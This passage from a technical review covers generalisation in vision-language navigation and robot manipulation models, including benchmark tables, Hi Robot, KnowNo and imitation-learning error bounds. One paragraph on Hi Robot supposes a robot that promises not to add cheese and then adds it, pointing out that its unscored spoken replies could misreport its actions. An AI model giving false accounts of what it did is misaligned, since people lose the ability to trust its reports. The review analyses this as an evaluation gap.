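Recent models do better with less navigation data. *GroundingVLN* (2026) first trained on 188,000 images from 21,000 R2R and RxR routes, paired with written reasoning about what the images show. It then used reinforcement learning on 16,000 samples. Its success rate on R2R-CE is 69.9%, compared with 47.0% for Uni-NaVid. *FutureNav* (2026) reached 55.5% with no data beyond the standard VLN-CE routes. Both have newer backbones than Uni-NaVid, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the training method.

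### Results in new houses

The drop in performance from seen to unseen buildings has become much smaller since 2017. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) provides the clearest current comparison. It describes VLN-AIEP, a model with fewer than half a billion parameters.

| Model and test | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2017, R2R | 38.6% | 21.8% |
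| Best model of Krantz and colleagues (2020), R2R-CE | 37% | 32% |
| VLN-AIEP (2026), R2R | 81% | 77% |
| VLN-AIEP (2026), RxR | 85.9% | 74.5% |

In the 18 buildings of the final R2R test, VLN-AIEP scores 74%, about 12 points below people. Having to move freely lowers its score more than entering a new house does. On R2R-CE, where it cannot jump between photographs, it scores 60% in unseen buildings, 17 points less than on R2R. The two versions don't contain exactly the same routes, so this difference is approximate.

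Scores in unseen buildings are probably a little inflated. According to Krantz and colleagues, researchers commonly stop training at the point where these scores are best. The unseen buildings therefore influence which version of a model researchers report, even though the model never trains on them.

Papers on fine-tuned VLMs usually report only the unseen score. The table shows the three models from 2024 and three of the strongest that *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) lists. That paper's comparison also includes a general model navigating the same houses.

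| Model | R2R-CE success | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 37.4% | 35.9 | 23.8% (no RxR training) |
| Uni-NaVid | 47.0% | 42.7 | 48.7% |
| NaVILA | 54.0% | 49.0 | 49.3% |
| Image2Nav (one camera) | 70.3% | 65.6 | 70.7% |
| GroundingVLN (three cameras with depth) | 69.9% | 64.1 | 75.1% |
| ABot-N1 (three cameras) | 70.9% | 67.5 | 73.9% |

SPL (here multiplied by 100) is close to the success rate in every row, so robots that reach the goal mostly take a fairly direct route. Models have become better at stopping at the goal. NaVid came within 3 metres of it in 49.1% of attempts but stopped there in 37.4%. For ABot-N1 the figures are 75.2% and 70.9%.

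A new style of instruction can be harder for a navigation model than a new building. NaVILA succeeded in 34.3% of attempts on RxR-CE when Cheng and colleagues trained it without any RxR data, and in 49.3% when they included RxR data. The test buildings were new to the model both times. Some of the 15-point gain may come from practice on longer routes, since RxR differs from R2R in route length as well as wording.

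Researchers have also tested agents on new kinds of object, by asking them to find something instead of following a route. On the HM3D-OVON test, one earlier model found 41.3% of objects from categories in its training data and 18.3% of objects from new categories. Uni-NaVid scored 41.3% and 39.5%. This small gap doesn't show near-perfect generalisation, because Uni-NaVid had not trained on the test's data. Its own object-finding data covered just six categories, such as sofas and toilets, so most of the "seen" categories were as new to it as the "unseen" ones.

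### Navigation on real robots

NaVid controlled a small wheeled robot in a meeting room, an office, a laboratory and a lounge, with 25 simple and 25 complex instructions in each. Simple instructions named one landmark, while complex ones chained two to five such steps. The robot had to stop within 1.5 metres of the goal. NaVid followed 85 of the 100 simple instructions and 47 of the 100 complex ones. The best of the older methods, which builds a map as it goes, followed 51 and 22, respectively.

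NaVid's overall success rate was 66% in real rooms, compared with 37.4% in simulation. Half the real-world instructions had a single step and each real-world test took place in one area, so the higher rate doesn't show that real rooms are easier.

Cheng and colleagues tested NaVILA on a four-legged robot in a workspace, a home and outdoors, using 25 instructions repeated three times each. It succeeded in 88% of all attempts and 75% of those with complex instructions. In the home, it followed every simple instruction but only 67% of the complex ones, which could involve several rooms. A version trained without the YouTube videos followed 47% of the simple instructions and 40% of the complex ones in the home. It failed every attempt outdoors, where the full version succeeded in 14 of 15. Each home percentage comes from 15 attempts and is therefore uncertain, but the videos clearly helped. The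 same VLM also ran on a humanoid robot without retraining, and followed 93% of simple instructions and 67% of complex ones in the workspace.

Simulating realistic physics can lower success only slightly if the locomotion policy is good. In a simulator that models the robot's legs and collisions, NaVILA succeeded in 50.2% of attempts on the four-legged robot, compared with 51.3% when the simulator carried out each command perfectly. On a larger humanoid, success fell to 45.3%. More groups now run such tests. For instance, *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) includes a simulated test that records how often the robot falls.

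### What a household robot must do with talk

People at home seldom give instructions that are complete, correct and final, as those in R2R are. A home robot therefore needs to combine instructions from several turns of conversation, ask when a request is ambiguous, accept corrections and report truthfully what it has done. For example, if someone tells it to clean up after breakfast, it may have to ask whether to throw away the half slice of toast. If it picks up the newspaper and someone says "that's not rubbish", it should put the newspaper back and remember two minutes later that it stays. It should also tell them if it couldn't get the pan clean.

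### Simulated chores, 2020 to 2022

Three simulated tests shaped early research on these abilities. ALFRED, which Shridhar and colleagues published in 2020, has 25,743 written instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of household chores. *OPEx* (2024) describes ALFRED's seven task types, which include heating an object and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. Each task has a one-sentence goal and step-by-step instructions. The agent succeeds if it meets every goal condition within the step limit.

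The first ALFRED model completed 4.0% of tasks in rooms from its training data and 0.4% in new rooms. Its partial-credit score fell only from 9.4% to 7.0%, so that score alone would hide how rarely the model finished tasks in new rooms.

ALFRED contains no conversation. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (2023) criticises it for assuming that the agent can always find the objects it needs, and for giving the agent no way to clear up a misunderstanding. *DialFRED* (2022) extended ALFRED with 53,000 questions and answers, so that an agent could ask for help during a task. The questions fall into a few fixed types, such as where an object is or what it looks like, and a program can answer them from the simulator's records, whereas a real person might misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

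*TEACh* (2021) instead recorded real conversations between people working in pairs in a simulated house. A Commander, who knew the task, typed messages to a Follower, who controlled the robot and could write back. The dataset has over 3,000 sessions. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), they average more than 13 messages and 131 robot actions, compared with 50 actions in ALFRED.

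Rooms in TEACh are also less convenient for the agent than those in ALFRED. *DANLI* (2022) points out that a sink in TEACh may already be full of dishes, and that a mug may be dirty or have water in it. In ALFRED, mugs are empty and clean unless the task is to wash one. An agent in TEACh must also work out from the conversation which steps are already done.

Even so, TEACh's variety is modest, with 12 task types in 109 simulated environments. Its 438 task variants include a salad with one slice of tomato and a salad with two as separate variants. In two of its three benchmarks, the agent continues or re-enacts a recorded conversation, so it cannot ask a question that the human Follower didn't ask. In the third, programs play both roles and can write to each other freely. They are scored on success rate and SPL, so a false message is not penalised unless it makes the task fail.

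These tests are now mostly of historical interest, and recent scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *AgentSpec* (2026), for example, tests the agent on seven tasks from ALFRED, such as putting two pillows on a sofa, and gives it a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. For dialogue, a navigation test called CVDN still allows a comparison of seen and unseen buildings. The agent reads a finished conversation about where to go and is scored by how many metres closer to the goal it gets. VLN-AIEP gets 8.06 metres closer in seen buildings and 6.44 in unseen ones, a drop of 20%. The test doesn't involve asking questions.

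### Hi Robot

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converses with the user while controlling a real robot. It has two levels, both based on the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The high-level policy receives the camera images and what the user has said, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level policy, the VLA π0, receives the images, the robot's joint positions and the short command, but not the user's original request, and outputs a chunk of movements.

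The high-level policy runs every second and as soon as the user speaks. For example, someone might ask for a vegetarian sandwich, then say "that's all, no more" while the robot is reaching for the tomato. The system transcribes the speech, the high-level policy writes a new command based on the current images and the remark, and the arm changes course. The policy can also write a reply, which a speech program reads aloud.

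π0 could already learn from ordinary demonstrations, but the high-level policy needed examples of people making complicated requests. Recording enough of these would have been slow, so Shi and colleagues generated them backwards. They cut recordings of remotely steered robots into skills lasting one to three seconds, each with a label. They then showed a large VLM the images, the label and the skills that came before, and had it invent something a person might have said to bring about that skill. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Their prompts asked for particular kinds of remark, including prohibitions, corrections and constraints such as an allergy, along with suitable replies from the robot. The high-level policy trained on the resulting pairs by ordinary next-token prediction.

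The tests covered clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf, using a one-armed robot, a two-armed robot and a mobile robot with two arms. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the scorer did not know which method was running. Instruction accuracy was the share of high-level commands that fitted both the request and the scene. Task progress, a partial-credit score, was the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

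Hi Robot's instruction accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that directed the same π0 policy. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the robot was moving, and at one point instructed it to "pick up bermuda triangle". The comparison is little evidence of how the general models of late 2026 would perform.

Other comparisons in the study better explain why the design works. A version trained without the invented conversations gave commands that suited the scene but ignored remarks like "this is not trash". π0 trained on the same conversations, but with no high-level policy, often went back to clearing everything off the table. When a human expert typed the short commands, the arm carried them out almost flawlessly. So the main weakness on these tasks was choosing the next step, whereas the failures that Zhang,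 Qi and Zheng catalogued in their manipulation study were mostly mechanical. The difference probably arose because Hi Robot's low-level policy had been trained on these same three activities.

These trials tested new requests within familiar activities. The team trained a separate high-level policy for each task, so the sandwich policy never had to clear a table. They expected a single policy for all tasks to be feasible but did not test one.

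The robot may also misreport what it does. The high-level policy isn't told directly whether the arm succeeded, although it can look at the new images. It learns its spoken replies by imitating ones that another model generated, and neither score covers them. A robot that said "Sure, I won't put cheese on it" and then added cheese would lose marks for the cheese but not for the false reply.

### Deciding when to ask

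Hi Robot can ask for clarification, but it has no explicit rule for when to do so. Such a rule has to stop the robot from annoying people with questions about every plate, but still make it ask before throwing away something that might matter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which sets the threshold for asking with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

A language model first lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities can be badly miscalibrated, so the developers check them against a set of example requests for which they know the right action. For each example, they compute

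s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right action)

Suppose there are 99 examples and the user wants the robot to be right 90% of the time. The method sorts the 99 values of s and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that value is 0.7, the robot will from then on consider every action with a probability of at least 0.3.

Suppose someone says "put the mug away". The model gives the cupboard 0.48, the dishwasher 0.41 and the sink 0.07. Two actions pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "put the dirty mug away", the dishwasher might have had 0.85, and the robot would have put the mug there without asking. If a user requires 99% reliability, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

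The right action will be among those the robot considers at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the robot will then ask more questions. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success levels that users chose, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action, not errors in recognising objects or moving the arm. It assumes that the person answers the robot's questions faithfully and that new requests come from the same distribution as the examples. A developer can meet the second condition for a fixed set of kitchen tasks. In a family's home, though, the requests most likely to require a question from the robot are often the unusual ones, and the 90% figure may not hold for those.

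## Why theory predicts failure outside the training data

Most guarantees in machine learning, like KnowNo's, depend on new cases coming from the same distribution as the examples. A new kitchen or a new task can break this condition. The robot can also break it in a familiar kitchen, because its actions determine what it sees next.

### Small mistakes over many steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the excess cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

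J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the policy's total cost over T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's total cost. The error rate ε is how often the policy chooses a wrong action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

A robot that makes 50 movements a second, and takes new pictures after every 25, makes 1,000 decisions in a little over eight minutes. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 1,000, the highest total cost possible. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time on the demonstrator's recordings could therefore fail from start to finish without violating the bound. This happens in the worst case, when the policy always makes a mistake at the first step and never recovers. On the recordings it is wrong at only that one step in 1,000, so its measured error rate is 0.001.

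If a robot has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 1,000-step task, it has a 63% chance of making at least one. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 368 steps off course. If it always recovers at the next step, it spends an average of one step off course. The ability to recover therefore matters as much as the error rate, but ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries because skilled people seldom need them.

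Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which NaVid's developers used in simulation. Over several rounds, it adds the missing examples by labelling the situations that the policy reaches on its own. After enough rounds, one of the policies has an excess cost of about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

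With u = 1, the excess cost in the example falls from 1,000 to about 1. But u is small only if the expert can undo the mistake. If a robot drops and breaks a glass, even an expert cannot finish the task, so u may be as large as T. DAgger's bound is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

Ross and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and DAgger on video games. In a kart-racing game, extra demonstration laps did not help behaviour cloning, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped some distance before reaching obstacles, so no demonstration showed how to get unstuck.

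Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth. They analysed the loss −log π(a | x, i), which RT-2 also uses, assuming that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and that a single network makes every decision. Under these assumptions, the excess cost grows at most in proportion to T. It does not grow with T if the total cost has a fixed limit, for example when the robot is scored only on whether it finishes the task.

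They prove an upper limit on the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point in an attempt. The limit depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy, but not on the length of the task. Long tasks leave less room for error at each step, but each demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the policies worse.

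This result considerably weakens the case for quadratic growth, but its assumptions are demanding. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and the robot must start in the same kinds of situation as the demonstrator. Quadratic growth can also return when the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do.

### Errors in continuous movements

A predicted token can match the demonstrator's exactly, but a continuous movement is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push quickly fades. For example, if each step enlarged an existing error by 1%, an error of 0.01 mm would reach about 21 cm after 1,000 steps.

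The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell the systems apart, so a smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

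The theorem for stable systems applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time and whose random noise, if any, has the same distribution in every situation. It does not cover π0, because π0 produces movements in chunks and its use of flow matching lets the spread of possible movements differ between situations.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially. Their proof requires that the system be stable without feedback from the policy, and that the robot carry out a long enough part of each chunk before it takes new pictures. The total error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. Robot arms roughly meet the stability condition when the policy outputs target positions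 and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them.

In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. Predicting long chunks mattered much less than carrying them out. Chunking severely hurt the performance of a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant feedback.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for unstable systems, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in its errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random disturbances to the expert's commands in some demonstrations but kept the intended commands as labels, so the data included small deviations and the expert's corrections. In simulated running and walking, this worked about as well as DAgger and needed only one round of data collection. The policies received the simulated robot's exact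 state instead of camera images, so the tests did not include perception errors.

### Chains of subtasks

Clearing up after breakfast might take a robot 20 subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing the dishwasher. If it completes each one 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish the whole job 90% of the time, it would need to complete each subtask about 99.5% of the time.

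If the robot can retry each failed subtask, and the second attempt is independent of the first, both attempts fail with probability 0.05². This raises the success rate on each subtask to 99.75%, and on the whole job to 0.9975²⁰, or 95%.

Retries are seldom independent, though. Suppose the gripper can always pick up 95% of the family's crockery and never the other 5%. First attempts then succeed 95% of the time, and second attempts add nothing. Even when an object is not especially difficult, a policy given almost the same image will tend to make almost the same movement, as Mario did against the obstacle. A failed grasp may also push the mug behind the toaster, and the robot has to detect the failure before it can try again. If second attempts work half the time, the whole job succeeds 60% of the time.

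In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a mechanism that could make failures repeat. They recorded activity inside a vision-language-action model while a real arm picked up a block. They then moved the block 10 to 15 cm and copied the recorded activity into the network during new attempts. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on air or picked up a different block. The recorded activity evidently represented a location rather than the block. Because the researchers forced this behaviour, the result doesn't show how often an unmodified policy would repeat a mistake.

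Failures of different subtasks may not be independent either. If poor lighting causes most of them, they will cluster in the same attempts, and the robot will finish the whole job more than 36% of the time. But completing one subtask may leave a scene that no demonstration covers.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check with a real-robot test. π0.5 put a single block in a box in 25 of 30 attempts. If success on each block were independent, it should have managed two blocks in about 21 of 30 attempts and three in about 17. It managed 19 and 13, and two of the three other models tested also fell slightly short of their predicted results. Chance could explain gaps of this size, but the longer tasks were also less familiar because the demonstrations showed only one block at a time.

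### When the picture gives away the task

Long tasks are not the only difficulty, because a policy can also learn to ignore what people tell it. Let v be the camera image, l the instruction and a the action. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | v, l) = p(a | v) × p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

p(a | v) is the probability of the action given the image alone. The other two terms are the probability of the instruction given the image and the action, and its probability given the image alone.

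Suppose every demonstration starts with a mug on a counter. The instruction is to put it in the dishwasher in half of them and in the cupboard in the other half. Given only the image, the dishwasher instruction and a movement towards the dishwasher each have a probability of 0.5. Given that the arm moves towards the dishwasher, the dishwasher instruction has a probability of 1. The formula therefore gives the movement a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1 when the instruction is known, so using the instruction lowers the loss on that choice from about 0.7 to 0.

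Now suppose that every demonstration in this kitchen puts the mug in the dishwasher. All the terms equal 1, so a policy that ignores the instruction has the same loss as one that follows it, and behaviour cloning favours neither. The two policies behave differently only when somebody asks for the mug to go in the cupboard. More generally, the instruction can lower the average loss by at most H(l | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. This bound is 0.69 for two equally likely tasks and zero for one.

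Robot datasets are prone to this problem. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that each demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction, so the data vary much less in language than in what the robot sees and does.

A fine-tuned model can also learn to select its task from the camera angle instead of the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second viewpoint. When they asked for the second task from the first viewpoint, the robot did the first task.

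They also derived a score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the viewpoint predicts the task when two datasets share no viewpoints or tasks. The score is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the score is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the score falls to 0.33. Filming some of the same tasks from the same angles in both datasets weakens the link further.

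Lian and colleagues tested how much a policy can achieve without instructions by training a VLA on images alone and comparing it with the ordinary version. The table gives success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and the four parts of LIBERO.

| Test | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
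| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal has ten tasks in a single scene, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by choosing a task at random. Elsewhere, a policy can mostly infer the task from the scene, so a high score is weak evidence that it understands instructions. Other papers, including *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), have measured this neglect of instructions directly, although Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two recent models react strongly to directional words.

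The ordinary version's 97.4% score on Goal is also a reply to the shortcut argument, because it shows that standard training can teach a policy to use instructions when the scene leaves a real choice. Lian and colleagues consider collecting more data from such scenes the fundamental solution, but replacing existing datasets would be expensive. They designed LangForce to change the training method instead.

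LangForce adds 64 trainable tokens between the VLM and the part that produces movements. It processes each example twice, once with the new tokens having access only to the image and once with access to the instruction as well. An extra loss term rewards the model when the tokens from the image-only version make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. This is meant to make the features used for choosing movements carry information about the task. Only the version with access to the instruction runs on the robot.

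Lian and colleagues trained on real recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator, on four tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the new tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, and the new training objective accounted for the rest. One passage in the paper gives 63.5% for the full system, so the gain may be smaller. The gain also varied by task. Success rose from 54% to 79% at putting an eggplant in a basket, but only from 29% to 33% at stacking blocks.

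SimplerEnv measures task completion, which may improve for reasons other than better use of language. A test with a real robot arm and four kinds of vegetable depended more directly on choosing the right object. In that test, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the ordinary version in 71. With a block whose colour was absent from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and the ordinary version in 2. The method seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

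### A new kitchen as a new distribution

Moving the robot to another home raises a more general question, which is how much accuracy a predictor loses when its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the standard answer for yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

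Suppose h predicts from a picture whether a particular grip will hold a cup. Its error rate is ε_S(h) in the test kitchens (S) and ε_T(h) in the family's kitchen (T).

The term ½d(S, T) measures how much the pictures differ between the two settings, in ways that matter to this type of predictor. Any two predictors that the network could represent disagree at some rate in each setting, and the term is the largest difference between those two rates over all such pairs. Low sun and an unfamiliar counter would tend to increase it.

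The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single predictor could achieve in the two settings. For example, the test kitchens might have rigid plastic cups, while the family has paper ones that look the same in close-up but crumple under the same grip. No predictor that sees only the close-up can be right about both, so λ is large, and more pictures of the plastic cups would not reduce it.

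If the error in the test kitchens is 5%, the difference term is 20% and λ is 3%, the error in the family's kitchen is at most 28%. In practice, the difference term is probably much larger. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. A modern vision network could almost certainly distinguish photographs of two kitchens, which would push ½d(S, T) close to its maximum of 1. The bound would then allow any error rate, even if the robot worked well in both kitchens.

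Engineers can try to make the network's features similar in both kitchens. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a lower bound on the combined error λ for any method of this kind. Removing information about which kitchen the robot is in may also remove the clue that its cups are paper.

Even a small bound would guarantee nothing about a robot that acts on its own predictions. The theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, but the robot's movements change the pictures it receives next. A slightly wrong grip tilts the cup, and the next picture may resemble nothing in either set. He and Xu therefore use the bound only as an analogy for diagnosing problems. They add that continuous actions and incomplete views of the scene also fall outside the theorem's assumptions, and that the comparison makes sense for a different robot body only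 if it has a matching set of inputs and outputs.

### The size of the effects

The quadratic bound and the domain-adaptation bound are upper limits, so they show that failure is possible but not that it is likely. The results on exponential growth show that some systems fail badly, but nobody has shown that a kitchen robot resembles those systems. Predicting the robot's success rate requires knowing how often it recovers from its own mistakes, which engineers have to measure on the robot.

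Measurements also differ a lot between models. When Grant and colleagues copied a model's internal activity from one simulated task into another, π0.5 reproduced the movements of the old task in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. The theory does not predict these particular numbers.

Broad pretraining could in principle reduce all of these problems. Recordings from many homes would contain more mistakes and recoveries, more tasks for each kind of scene, and more kitchens like the family's. But π0 had been pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data, and it still learned to rely on the camera angle when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it. Their fine-tuning data paired each task with a single viewpoint, which is an extreme case, so broad pretraining may protect a policy when the fine-tuning data are more varied.

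## Tests that change the scene, the wording or the task

A direct way to find out what a policy has learned is to change one thing about a task it does well and test it again. Many such tests start from LIBERO because almost every recent VLA has a LIBERO score for comparison.

### LIBERO and the 97% score

Liu, Zhu and colleagues published LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2023. VLA developers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts somewhere different in each task, such as on the stove or next to a box of cookies. In the Object suite, the arm puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The Goal suite's tasks, such as turning on the stove, all take place in the same scene. Most tasks in the Long suite combine two steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the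 door. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks, then usually run each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, scenes and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that a person would hardly notice.

Scores on LIBERO rose quickly. *NF-VLA* (2026) lists an average of 76.5% for OpenVLA, which scored 53.7% on the Long suite, and 98.4% for its own model. OpenVLA-OFT reached 97.1% with the same robot pretraining as OpenVLA, so its gain of about 20 points must come from how it learns the LIBERO tasks. Predicting whole chunks of movement and adding a wrist camera probably account for much of the gain. LIBERO can no longer rank the best models reliably, because the scores of two models that both have a true success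 rate of 97% can easily differ by a point by chance.

### Seven changes, one at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models without retraining them. An earlier simulated test, THE COLOSSEUM (2024), made 14 kinds of change to 20 tasks, including changes to lighting, textures and camera position, but did not vary the instruction or the arm's starting pose. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's results on LIBERO-Plus.

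| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Textures of the walls, floor or table | 92.4% |
| Brightness, colour or direction of the light | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% |
| Extra objects, or a new position for the target object | 77.1% |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% |

Some camera changes were large, moving the camera up to twice as far away or up to 75 degrees around the scene, while others only turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The starting-pose changes shifted the joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). An arm that starts in an unfamiliar pose is off the demonstrated path from the first step, so this is the covariate shift that theory predicts will be a problem. π0 was even more fragile. Its success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera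 view and to 6.6% with a new starting pose.

The wrist camera helped a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without it succeeded in 16.8% of attempts when the main camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and kept the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The models' use of the wrist camera probably explains why changes in lighting did little harm, since its close-up view changes less than the main camera's view of the whole room.

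Extra objects on the table barely affected five of the ten models, but moving the target object lowered success considerably. These models had apparently learned the object's usual position better than how to find it.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 attempts for each combination. If the effects of two changes were independent, a policy that keeps 60% of its successes after one and 40% after the other would keep 24% after both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence would imply. A new home changes the light, the counter and the position of every object at once, so results for single changes probably make a policy look more robust than it is.

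### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 percentage points. Fei and colleagues then left the instruction blank to test whether the model was following the new wording or largely ignoring instructions, and success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Bayes' rule suggests that a policy gains little from learning the instructions when the scene alone identifies the task.

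Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions significantly reduced performance only on the Long suite, but the images-only policy that Lian and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on the Goal suite. It is unclear why the two studies disagree.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues made larger changes to the task. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with the following results for π0.5.

| What changed | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
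|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | 97% | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 97% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Background | 46% | 46% | 73% | 46% |
| Position of the objects | 38% | 20% | 17% | 8% |
| The task itself | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The new tasks used only objects and actions from the training data, but π0.5 almost never completed them, and OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. OpenVLA and π0 also almost never succeeded when the objects had moved. π0 did much better on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus (70.4%), probably because many of those changes only add objects and the others move the target less.

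π0.5 averaged 38% on the Goal suite with moved objects because it succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts on four tasks and in none on the other six. A policy that had learned to locate objects, but imperfectly, would be more likely to score somewhere in between on most tasks.

In another test, Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. They concluded that high LIBERO scores reflect memorisation. That seems largely right, but Lian and colleagues found evidence that an ordinary policy does use instructions on the Goal suite. Both findings could be explained if each instruction works as a label that selects one of ten learned movements. A new sentence would then select one of the old movements or nothing useful, even if every word in it is familiar. This would also explain why a model that could put the bowl on the stove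 and turn the stove on failed when asked to do one after the other.

More recent results suggest that some models react to words without understanding them. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 22 changes, each at three strengths. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its usual success rate under most kinds of altered wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. A policy that ignored its instructions completely would not have failed this way. Five of the other six models were much less affected.

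### Reaching the right object and missing it

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task, because a success rate alone does not show where an attempt went wrong. The paper's test, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks built on SimplerEnv. In most, the robot must put one object on another, with unfamiliar objects, more complicated wording or distractions. The table shows results for π0 after fine-tuning on BridgeV2, a large set of recordings from real robots.

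| Condition | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Instruction with a negation | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Object described by common knowledge | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| The same, with misleading objects nearby | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
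| Average | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |

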